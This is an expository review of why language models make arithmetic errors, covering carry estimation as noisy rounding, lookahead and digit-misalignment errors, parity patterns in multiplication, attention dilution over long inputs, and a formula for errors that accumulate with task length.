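The kind of error a model makes can hint at its mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. The model's logits rose and fell with a period of 10, so numbers with the correct last digit got high scores even if they were the wrong size. The logits also tended to decline as the numbers got larger, which would explain why answers were more often too low than too high. A failure to carry explains the errors less well, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

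GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, made a different kind of near miss in an informal test. The tester asked for the remainder when each number from 970 to 1025 is divided by 57, and told the model to reply with only the number. For 1025 the correct answer is 56, because 1025 = 17 × 57 + 56. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%, although the remainder can't be larger than 56. Across the test, its most likely answer was usually within 3 of the correct one and usually had a probability above 80%.

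A high probability shows that the model favors an answer strongly over the alternatives, whether or not it is correct. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, that token is e^d times as probable. At most 2% of the probability was left for 56, so its logit was more than 3 below that of 59. The errors look like those of a good size estimate with nothing reliable to correct it, but nobody has traced the mechanism behind them. The test is also weak evidence about newer models, or about GPT-4.1 when it can write out its steps.

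### Digits, words and code

This matters more because models appear to reuse much of the same mechanism across different ways of posing a problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in lists of academic references, where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 dates from 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the Anthropic researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

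Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and identified the important neurons for each format separately. A core set of neurons was important in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the support for the correct answer, and removing them destroyed it.

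Llama-3-8B used the same neurons across formats, but its accuracy varied. On 2,520 multiplication problems, it answered 97% correctly when they were written in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Testing its answers only in code would have greatly overstated its accuracy in the other two formats.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format.

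The repair doesn't show where the activations went wrong, because the successful run already contains the answer by these layers and the experiment partly copies that answer. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example when attention moved the numbers to the last position. The shared neurons also changed roles somewhat between formats. On average, only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same types of heuristic in all three, although the types overlapped much more than they would by chance.

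### Is it an algorithm after all?

A mixture of heuristics that gives the right answer everywhere in its range is an algorithm, since an algorithm does not have to resemble long addition. It is also a guaranteed approximation, like the rough scores of the small networks. But Llama3-8B's mixture makes mistakes even when adding numbers up to 300, and a model that was always right on problems written in symbols could still fail on problems written in words.

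The mechanism matters most outside the tested range. Long addition repeats one small step for each digit, so the same procedure works for numbers of any length. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a result of 48,163, and a model that has to write this number as several tokens needs another method to join the parts. Nikankin and colleagues note that their conclusions might not hold for models that read and write numbers one digit at a time. Such models can add column by column, but they still have to compute the carry from each column to the next.

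## Carries as rounded estimates

On paper, people add long numbers from right to left, so they have each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so to get the first digit of 256 + 142 right, it has to account for any carry from the tens and units into the hundreds. Those columns come to 56 + 42 = 98, so there is no carry and the answer starts with 3. If the second number were 145, they would come to 101 and the answer would start with 4.

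One way to find the carry is to estimate what flows in from the right and round it down. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. It is the value flowing into a column from all the columns to its right, before rounding:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Any potential from 1 to just below 2 would give the same digit, so the thresholds are the whole numbers.

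### A noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues propose that language models estimate the potential imprecisely and then round it down. In their "noisy quantization model", the carry a language model uses is the whole part of Φ + ε, where ε is an error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

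Q(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. The first term is the chance that the estimate drops below the whole number underneath it, making the carry one too low. The second is the chance that the estimate reaches the next whole number, making the carry one too high.

Suppose σ is 0.05. In 256 + 142, the potential of the hundreds column is 0.98, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the threshold at 1, so the estimate crosses it 34% of the time. In 250 + 140, the potential is 0.90, two standard deviations below the threshold, and the risk is 2.3%. In 220 + 130, it is 0.50, ten standard deviations from either threshold, and the risk is practically zero. All three answers start with 3, so a correct output doesn't show how large the risk of error was.

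To test the formula, Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They told it to output only the answer and always took the token with the highest logit. They also cut off each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no error they analysed could be a consequence of an earlier one. Errors were most frequent where the potential was close to 1 or 2 and rarest around 1.5. The formula fitted the error rates best at σ ≈ 0.05, with an R² of 0.80. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average.)

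This is a good fit for a formula with one adjustable number, but it covers only answers whose first wrong digit was off by one. At the digit position that Wen and colleagues studied most closely, such answers made up 93% of the errors. The first digit of the answers also departed from the pattern, as did the last, which never receives a carry.

The word "noise" is slightly misleading here, because the researchers always took the highest logit, so the model should make the same mistake each time it gets the same sum. The bell curve describes how the estimate's error varies from one sum to another, so repeating a sum wouldn't show that a correct answer was nearly wrong. Wen and colleagues report a mistake on 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401. The correct answer is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model's answer began 1,315,289. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to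 899,060, so the potential at the wrong digit was about 0.90, and the model carried 1 instead of 0.

The fitted σ grew quickly when Wen and colleagues added more numbers at once. The percentages below are the error rates that the formula gives for each fitted σ:

| Numbers added | Fitted σ | Φ = 0.98 | Φ = 0.90 | Φ = 0.75 | Φ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 34% | 2.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
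| 4 | 0.12 | 43% | 20% | 1.9% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 47% | 34% | 16% | 4.6% |

Most potentials are safe with three numbers, but none are safe with five, because even a potential midway between two thresholds is only two standard deviations from each.

The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and in Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT on 10-digit numbers. The values of σ were 0.05 and 0.07, respectively, and the fit was somewhat worse (R² about 0.7). Wen and colleagues also found the pattern in an incompletely trained version of a small transformer that other researchers had trained only on addition. In the fully trained version, the internal states for different digits formed more clearly separated clusters. More training may therefore turn a rough estimate into something closer to an exact carry.

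### Reading the carry and moving it

To test whether the model computes anything like a potential, which the error rates alone can't show, Wen and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B at the point where it produces the fifth digit of its answer. The probes predicted the digit the model was about to output with 98.8% accuracy, the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6%, the incoming carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%. A probe for the potential gave the right carry after rounding down in 92.1% of cases. The probe that predicted whether the model's digit was right was the least accurate, at 82.4%, as one would expect if there is no sharp boundary between right and wrong digits near a threshold.

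The activations also varied smoothly with the potential among columns with the same sum. States with a potential of 0.9 were closer to states with a carry of 1 than states with a potential of 0.1 were.

The researchers then intervened. They took columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. The difference between the average activations in these two cases gave them a direction, and they pushed individual activations along it until the output changed:

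| Potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Push at which the digit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong digits, both with potentials at or near 2, changed under smaller pushes than the two right ones. But these are only four examples, and the pushes came just before the model converts its activations into logits. At that point, the direction from "carry 1" to "carry 2" is also the direction from "output 4" to "output 5". The experiment is good evidence that the mistakes near the threshold were narrow, but weaker evidence that an earlier step estimates a potential and rounds it.

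A stricter experiment on another model failed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied sums of two numbers in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with released versions from several stages of its training. Probes could read the carries here too. Dalton paired problems in which swapping one incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and tried to make the swap inside the model while it wrote out its working. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases with the finished model, and in 1.6% with an earlier version. Copying whole activations from one problem to the other never worked. Dalton can't tell whether the swaps were in the wrong place or whether the model stores carries in a form that such swaps don't capture. Either way, a probe can find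 a carry in a model without showing which activations the model uses to produce the answer.

### Checking a digit against its parts

A digit in a sum has to equal the column's own sum plus the incoming carry, apart from any tens. Wen and colleagues used this rule to catch errors while Qwen3-4B was writing its answer:

1. One probe reads the last digit of the column's sum, and another estimates the potential.
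2. The program lists every carry that is plausible given the estimate. With a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 1.96 could be anything from 1.86 to 2.06, so both 1 and 2 are plausible.
3. If the model's digit fits the column sum and any plausible carry, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with the column sum plus the rounded-down estimate.

This consistency check raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. With no tolerance, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made more of the right ones wrong, and the share of correct digits rose only to 87.27%. The tolerance helps because the probe's estimate is least reliable near a threshold, but it also means the check leaves many of the cases closest to a threshold unchanged.

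Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often still contains the correct information when it outputs a wrong digit. This complicates their account, because if the second probe read exactly the estimate that the model had rounded, rounding it again would give the same wrong carry and the check would correct nothing. The activations must therefore allow a better estimate than the one the model rounded. Part of the improvement may come from the probes themselves, since they are small networks with two hidden layers, trained on the true values.

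In an ablation that replaced one probe at a time with the true value, the carry accounted for more than twice as many errors as the column sum. With both probes and no tolerance, 86.7% of digits were correct. Supplying the true carry and keeping the probe for the column sum raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum and keeping the probe for the potential raised it to only 90.5%. Strictly, these are the probes' errors, but they fit the finding that most of the model's own mistakes are off by one.

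On Qwen3-8B, the check raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.6%, but replacing each digit with the output of a probe for the correct digit raised it to 95.5%. Since a calculator can already add correctly, the check is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to get sums right.

### Looking one column ahead

Errors at borderline carries have a simpler explanation. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry, and guess if that column doesn't settle it. When adding two numbers, they need to guess only if the two digits in that column add up to 9. In 256 + 142, the tens digits are 5 and 4, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units.

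The researchers tested three older open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit of an answer, probes could read the units digit less than 24% of the time, so the models seemed to make little use of the units. Most of their mistakes on the hundreds digit came when the tens digits added to 9. Llama-3 writes three digits per token and had the same difficulty when a carry had to cross from one token to the next.

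Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that guesses in these cases should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With a solved example in the prompt, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%. But the calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10% of the time, so the prediction should be 95%. Three of the four scores are above that, which suggests that the models often do better than guessing.

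The two accounts predict different error rates for a sum like 250 + 141. The tens digits add up to 9, so a model with a lookahead of one column would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. The potential is 0.91, so a noisy estimate with σ = 0.05 would be wrong only 3.6% of the time. The narrow peaks that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B favor the noisy estimate. When adding three numbers, a model that looked one column ahead would have to guess even at some potentials as low as 0.85, where σ = 0.05 implies almost no errors. The older models may really have had a shorter lookahead.

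### Long sums in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google looked for the same mistakes in much larger models. They generated 100 random sums of two numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model to write just the answer. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All of them got worse as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

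Most of the failures were "close carry" or misalignment errors. Bie and colleagues count an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if the digit is one too low and that column totals 10. These totals include any carry from further right, so the potential is within 0.1 of the threshold at 1. An error counts as a misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer match the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers sideways by up to ten places.

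| Model | Share of errors that were close carries or misalignments |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, but misalignment was the main problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Misalignment puts the answer far from the correct one. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the left gives 1,790,115, which is more than twice as large and wrong in nearly every digit. A small error in a carry could not produce this. A method that checks for potentials near a threshold would therefore miss these failures, even if it predicted close carries well.

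Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, with one or two left over if the length isn't a multiple of three. It was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so accuracy can be higher for a longer sum than for a shorter one. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one. Overall, though, the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors.

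Bie and colleagues tried a simple formula for borderline carries. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a sum with n borderline carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, a sum with two borderline carries comes out right 96% of the time, and a sum with 15 comes out right 74% of the time. They picked sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which were typically about 75 digits long because roughly one column in five is borderline. They set p to match each model's error rate and checked where in the answer the first carry error occurred.

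The formula predicted these positions closely for Gemma 3 27B and less well for some of the other models. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry. The noisy quantization model also implies that p is only an average, because a potential of 0.99 is riskier than one of 0.91. Errors that build up across steps need a different formula. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that one such formula didn't fit Gemini Pro's results on ordinary addition, but did once the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure.

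Bie and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy no longer dropped sharply with length. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Newer models are better at mental arithmetic, although the evidence is an informal test of multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) asked models to do seven multiplications, five times each, the hardest of which used two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. No model had passed the hardest problem in May 2025, but its answer key was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product. sanand0 corrected the key without retesting the older models, so the improvement on that problem may be smaller than it looks. Perfect scores on seven multiplication problems are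 also weak evidence about sums of 100 digits.

### Multiplication

Long multiplication also needs carries, but they can be much larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column holds 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8, or 170, and passes on a carry of 17. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested whether the noisy quantization model also describes errors in multiplication. They gave Qwen3.5-2B all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and fitted the formula to its errors. The best fit had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, much worse than a flat line. Errors occurred at all potentials instead of clustering near whole numbers.

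The poor fit could mean that the noise grows with the size of the carry, which a formula with a single σ can't capture. The mistakes are harder to reconcile with off-by-one carries. Across nearly 17,000 products of various lengths, Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct one. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so random errors would match it about 44% of the time. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can explain at most 7.3% of these errors.

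Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the evidence that language models represent numbers partly as waves, including one with a period of 2. Such waves seem to matter for multiplication. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), when a model was about to give a wrong product, researchers pushed its activations toward the wave pattern of the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of the errors. This tests the representation but isn't a method for correcting errors, since the researchers had to know the correct answer first.

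The parity effect may be limited to one family of models. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. However, these last two were so inaccurate that they may often have been guessing. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, the effect disappeared in the highest columns of the longest products, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. Those columns contained few digits to count, but the same model may well make different kinds of errors in different parts of one answer.

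The format of the numbers can determine whether a network learns to handle carries. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With the digits written together, the network got 1% of the products right. With a space between every two digits, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The researchers trained only one network without spaces, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

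They think the spaces help because each one gives the network a position that only has to produce the next digit. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit of the answer also has to produce the next. The spaces might also help by giving the network more positions to compute at, or by lining up the columns, but the experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

In the networks with spaces, the state at the space before a digit encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring, where the carries from 0 to 30 appear in order. Satariyan and colleagues copied this state between problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum. For the thousands digit, the output changed by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases, a much clearer result than Dalton got in a large pretrained model. For the next three columns to the left, copying the state only partly worked, because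 the network first assembles their carries at a neighboring position.

Nearly all the mistakes that remained after training were off by one, as they were in addition. The network may have got the carry wrong by one. But it also arranges the ten digits in order around a circle, so a small error in the digit's angle would have the same effect.

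## Longer inputs and the sudden loss of accuracy

A longer sum contains more borderline carries, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. Each step also becomes harder, because the model uses attention to find the few digits it needs among all the others, and attention becomes less precise as the input grows.

### How attention gets diluted

An attention head gives every position a score. It turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. Suppose the digit that the model needs is at one position, the target, whose score is higher by Δ than the scores of the n − 1 others. The target's weight is

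e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

At Δ = 10, the target gets as much attention weight as 22,000 other positions combined. Its weight is 0.96 among 1,000 positions and 0.18 among 100,000. In both cases it has far more weight than any other single position, but in the longer input 82% of the head's output comes from irrelevant positions.

Whether dilution leads to a wrong answer depends on what the other positions contribute. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, analyse a simple case, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. In one network they describe, attention works like a vote between 0 and 1. The first symbol has e^c votes, where c is its lead in attention score, and every other symbol has one. If e^c is 100, the first symbol outvotes the rest in every string of fewer than 100 symbols. But in a string of 150 symbols, a 1 followed only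 by 0s is outvoted 149 to 100, and the network gives the wrong answer.

In random strings, this flaw rarely causes errors until the strings are much longer, because the other symbols mostly cancel. At length 1,000, the typical imbalance among them is about 32 votes, so the network gets only about 8 in 10,000 strings wrong. At length 10,000, the typical imbalance is 100 votes and the error rate is about 16%.

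Chiang and Cholak suggest that training raises c only as far as the training lengths require. Their trained networks fit this explanation. The shorter the training strings were, the less attention the first symbol got in test strings of length 1,000, and networks trained on the shortest strings, of length 10, did barely better than guessing. They fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by log n. This turns e^c votes into n^c, so at c = 1 the first symbol has n votes against n − 1, a majority at any length. With this change, the networks learned the task perfectly from every training length. The change also slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation of sentences longer than those in training, but made no significant difference when the lengths matched.

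*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that dilution eventually affects every attention head in an ordinary transformer. If the inputs come from a finite vocabulary, the scores in a head stay between two fixed numbers, m and M, at any input length, because each layer is continuous and attention only averages. In an input of length n, the weight of any one position is therefore at most e^(M − m)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Multiplying the scores by log n removes the fixed limits, so the proof no longer applies.

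The theorem doesn't imply that dilution happens at lengths anyone uses. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread M − m in two small Google models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the average spread was 5.7, which allows a single position at most about 7% of the attention in that file. But the largest was 14.8, which allows a single position up to 96% even among 100,000 positions. In Gemma 7B, the largest was 32.7, so the limit has no practical effect.

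Veličković and colleagues also trained one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on that item in sets of the size used in training, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the size. Forcing the head to put all its weight on the highest-scoring item would not be a safe fix, because in larger sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. They instead propose sharpening the attention by an amount that depends on how spread out it is.

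Another remedy, used in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025), is to replace softmax with entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to every position whose score is below a cut-off. In one version, each remaining weight is the score minus the cut-off, and the cut-off is set so that the weights sum to one. For the scores 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, the cut-off is 1.47 and the weights are 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0 and 0. Adding a million positions with scores below the cut-off would not change these weights.

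A model trained on 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a synthetic test of recalling stored associations, using a version of the method that also learns to adjust the scores to the input length. The method works only if irrelevant positions stay below the cut-off. If the number of positions above it grows in proportion to the input, attention can become diluted again.

### Parity

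Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any symbol changes the answer, so the network has to take all of them into account. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proves that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes a transformer's final internal state by at most a constant divided by n. As strings get longer, the states for 50 ones and 51 ones become almost the same, and the loss approaches that of guessing. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem because it reads one symbol at a time and can flip a stored bit at every 1.

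This limits a transformer's confidence, but not necessarily its accuracy. Hahn proved a limit on accuracy for "hard" attention, where each head attends only to its highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the symbols can then make every head attend to them, so the output doesn't depend on most of the remaining symbols. Hahn notes that an equally strong result for ordinary attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

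Chiang and Cholak showed that perfect accuracy is possible by constructing a transformer for parity by hand. It works in three steps:

1. One attention head averages over all n positions. This gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
2. Each position compares its own number with k. Position k produces the signal 1/n, and all others produce 0.
3. One head that favours odd positions and another that favours even positions read this signal. The network subtracts the second result from the first, so the difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

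For even n, the size of the difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c measures how strongly the heads favour their positions. Since tanh(c) is always below 1, the size is less than 0.02 at n = 10 and less than 0.000002 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.5000005. It still classified every string correctly in a test with lengths up to 1,000.

The construction tolerates almost no error in its weights. If the weight that computes k/n is 0.1% too high and the string contains 500 ones, the computed position is 500.5 instead of 500. The signal splits equally between positions 500 and 501, so odd and even tie. If the weight is 0.2% too high, the computed position is 501 and the answer is wrong. Chiang and Cholak saw the same sensitivity when they varied this weight. It may explain why they could not train a transformer to learn parity with any settings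 they tried.

They also found that layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, can enlarge the margin. It rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. If the list contains s, −s and otherwise zeros, the result is the same for s = 0.02 as for s = 0.000002, so the margin no longer shrinks with length. But in practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the usual value of 0.00001, normalization can enlarge s by a factor of at most 316, so the margin still approaches zero as the input gets longer.

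Even without the constant, rescaling protects the answer only against later errors. It enlarges earlier errors along with s, so the answer for the string with 500 ones is still wrong when the weight is 0.2% too high.

### Errors that accumulate

Large language models can write out a long calculation, so they don't have to combine the whole input in a single pass. Their accuracy still often falls steeply beyond a certain length. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli derive a formula for this fall from four assumptions:

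1. On a given task, the model works like an ideal model that is always right, except that its parameters are slightly off. Just before it chooses a token, its internal state therefore differs from the ideal one by some error.
2. The token is wrong if the size of this error exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise right.
3. The largest error in an answer has q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v. The number q reflects how many wrong tokens are plausible.
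4. The variance grows with the length c of the task as v = σ²c^(2α), where σ and α are constants.

The whole answer is right if its largest error stays below τ, which means that the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, the integral of t^(q/2 − 1)e^(−t) from 0 to the second argument. Raju and Netrapalli set α = 1. For q = 2, the chance that the sum of the two squares exceeds τ² is exp(−τ²/(2v)), and the formula becomes

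accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, the typical error reaches the threshold at length 100. The table compares this formula with one for independent errors, where each step fails with the same probability p and accuracy is (1 − p)^c. The second formula described some models' carry errors in long addition. Setting p to 0.46% makes the two formulas agree at length 100.

| Length c | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
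|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9985% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 300 | 11% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

At length 30, accumulating errors produce a wrong answer only about once in 67,000 attempts, so a few hundred tests would almost certainly find no wrong answers. Independent errors would produce a wrong answer in about one test in eight. Under the formula for accumulating errors, accuracy stays nearly flat and then falls steeply, because the errors rarely change the answer until their total approaches the threshold.

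At very large lengths, accuracy falls more slowly than it would if the errors were independent. The errors then spread over a region much larger than the threshold, and an answer is right only if its error happens to be near zero. For each component, the density of a bell curve near its centre is proportional to 1/√v, or c^(−α). With q components, accuracy is therefore proportional to c^(−αq), or c^(−q) when α = 1. For q = 2, multiplying the length by ten reduces accuracy to about a hundredth, as the second-to-last column shows between lengths of 300 and 3,000. The paper's main text mistakenly doubles the exponent to −2αq, but its appendix has the correct expression.

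### Where the accumulation comes from

Raju and Netrapalli attribute the growing error to attention. If the parameters that compute attention scores are slightly wrong, every irrelevant position in the input can add a small error. As in approximate multiplication, the total error grows with the square root of the input's length if the individual errors are unrelated (α = ½) and in proportion to the length if they are in the same direction (α = 1). They could be in the same direction when the input consists of digits or other tokens from a small set, because every 7 adds nearly the same error if the model makes poor use of the digit's position.

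The errors at different steps of an answer are also related, because a position that the model encodes wrongly at the beginning disturbs every later step that reads it. Raju and Netrapalli therefore work with the largest error in the whole answer instead of a separate chance of failure at each step.

The test of the formula used about 200,000 prompts on three models from 2025 that could write out intermediate steps: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were list reversal, repeated multiplication and addition, a dynamic-programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, decimal addition with and without a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication. According to the fitted values of r, the typical error in list reversal reaches the threshold at 61 items for Flash, 66 for DeepSeek and 141 for Pro. When the models multiply 7,869 by another number, the error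 reaches the threshold at a length of only 7 to 11 digits.

The formula fitted almost all the results well, but the fits don't establish how the errors add up. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = ½ fitted as well as α = 1, and the best value was 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they can interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. They also didn't examine attention inside the models, and any other error that grows with length and has to cross a threshold could produce a similar curve.

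This formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain decimal addition until the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise uses different methods at different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. The good fit with a prescribed method supports their suspicion. However, the fitted q was 0.56, and q is meant to be the number of possible error directions, which can't be less than one.

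### Does reasoning collapse?

Other researchers have given more fundamental explanations for such failures. Shojaee and colleagues found that models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed as the puzzle got larger, and suggested that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity. Raju and Netrapalli removed most of the need for reasoning by putting a simple rule in the prompt: for move number n, write n in binary, find the last 1 and move the corresponding disk. They also gave the ten disks random labels so that the model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell steeply as they asked for more moves, and the formula fitted the results.

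Accuracy also falls steeply when a model only has to carry out a solution it was given, so a steep fall isn't evidence that the model can't work one out. But the experiment doesn't rule out planning as the problem in the original puzzle, where the models had no such rule.

Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers lack the capacity to compose functions, which means using the result of one function as the input to another. Raju and Netrapalli tested composition directly by giving models a starting number and having them repeatedly multiply by one listed number and add another. All three models did well on short lists, and their accuracy on longer ones followed the formula. A model that couldn't compose functions at all would have failed on the short lists too. A transformer's fixed number of layers does limit how many operations it can compose in a single pass, but writing out intermediate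 results provably raises that limit.

### Sporadic errors in a one-bit memory

The accumulation formula describes average accuracy at each length, but a model can also make rare errors on a task it otherwise performs perfectly. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied such errors with a task that requires remembering one bit. Strings alternate between instructions ("write", "read" or "ignore") and bits. *mGRADE* (2025) defines the task as requiring the bit after every "read" to equal the bit after the most recent "write". After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next bit must therefore be 1.

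Transformers trained on this task had a long tail of sporadic errors. Techniques that discourage overfitting removed only some of them. Liu and colleagues called the errors "attention glitches" and suggested that these glitches might explain some cases where language models contradict information in their input.

A simple attention head shows why such errors are hard to eliminate. It has to give more attention to "write" than to "ignore", and more to recent instructions than to older ones. Suppose its score is 30 points higher for a "write" and falls by 1 point for each instruction further back. The latest "write" then gets at least 63% of the attention that goes to writes, enough to determine the bit. But after more than 30 ignored instructions, the nearest "ignore" has a higher score than the latest "write". A slower decline would let the head handle more ignored instructions, but older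 writes could then receive more combined attention than the latest one. A test with frequent writes would never reveal the failure after many ignored instructions.

Later designs largely solved the task. *PaTH Attention* (2025), which changes how attention represents position, proves that for any chosen maximum length n, a two-layer network can solve it with accuracy above 1 − 1/n¹⁰⁰. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *TRA* (2025) uses threshold relative attention, which discards positions with low scores, and reports trained transformers with 100% accuracy in every run. Previously, only a type of recurrent network had achieved this. Two other recent designs came very close.

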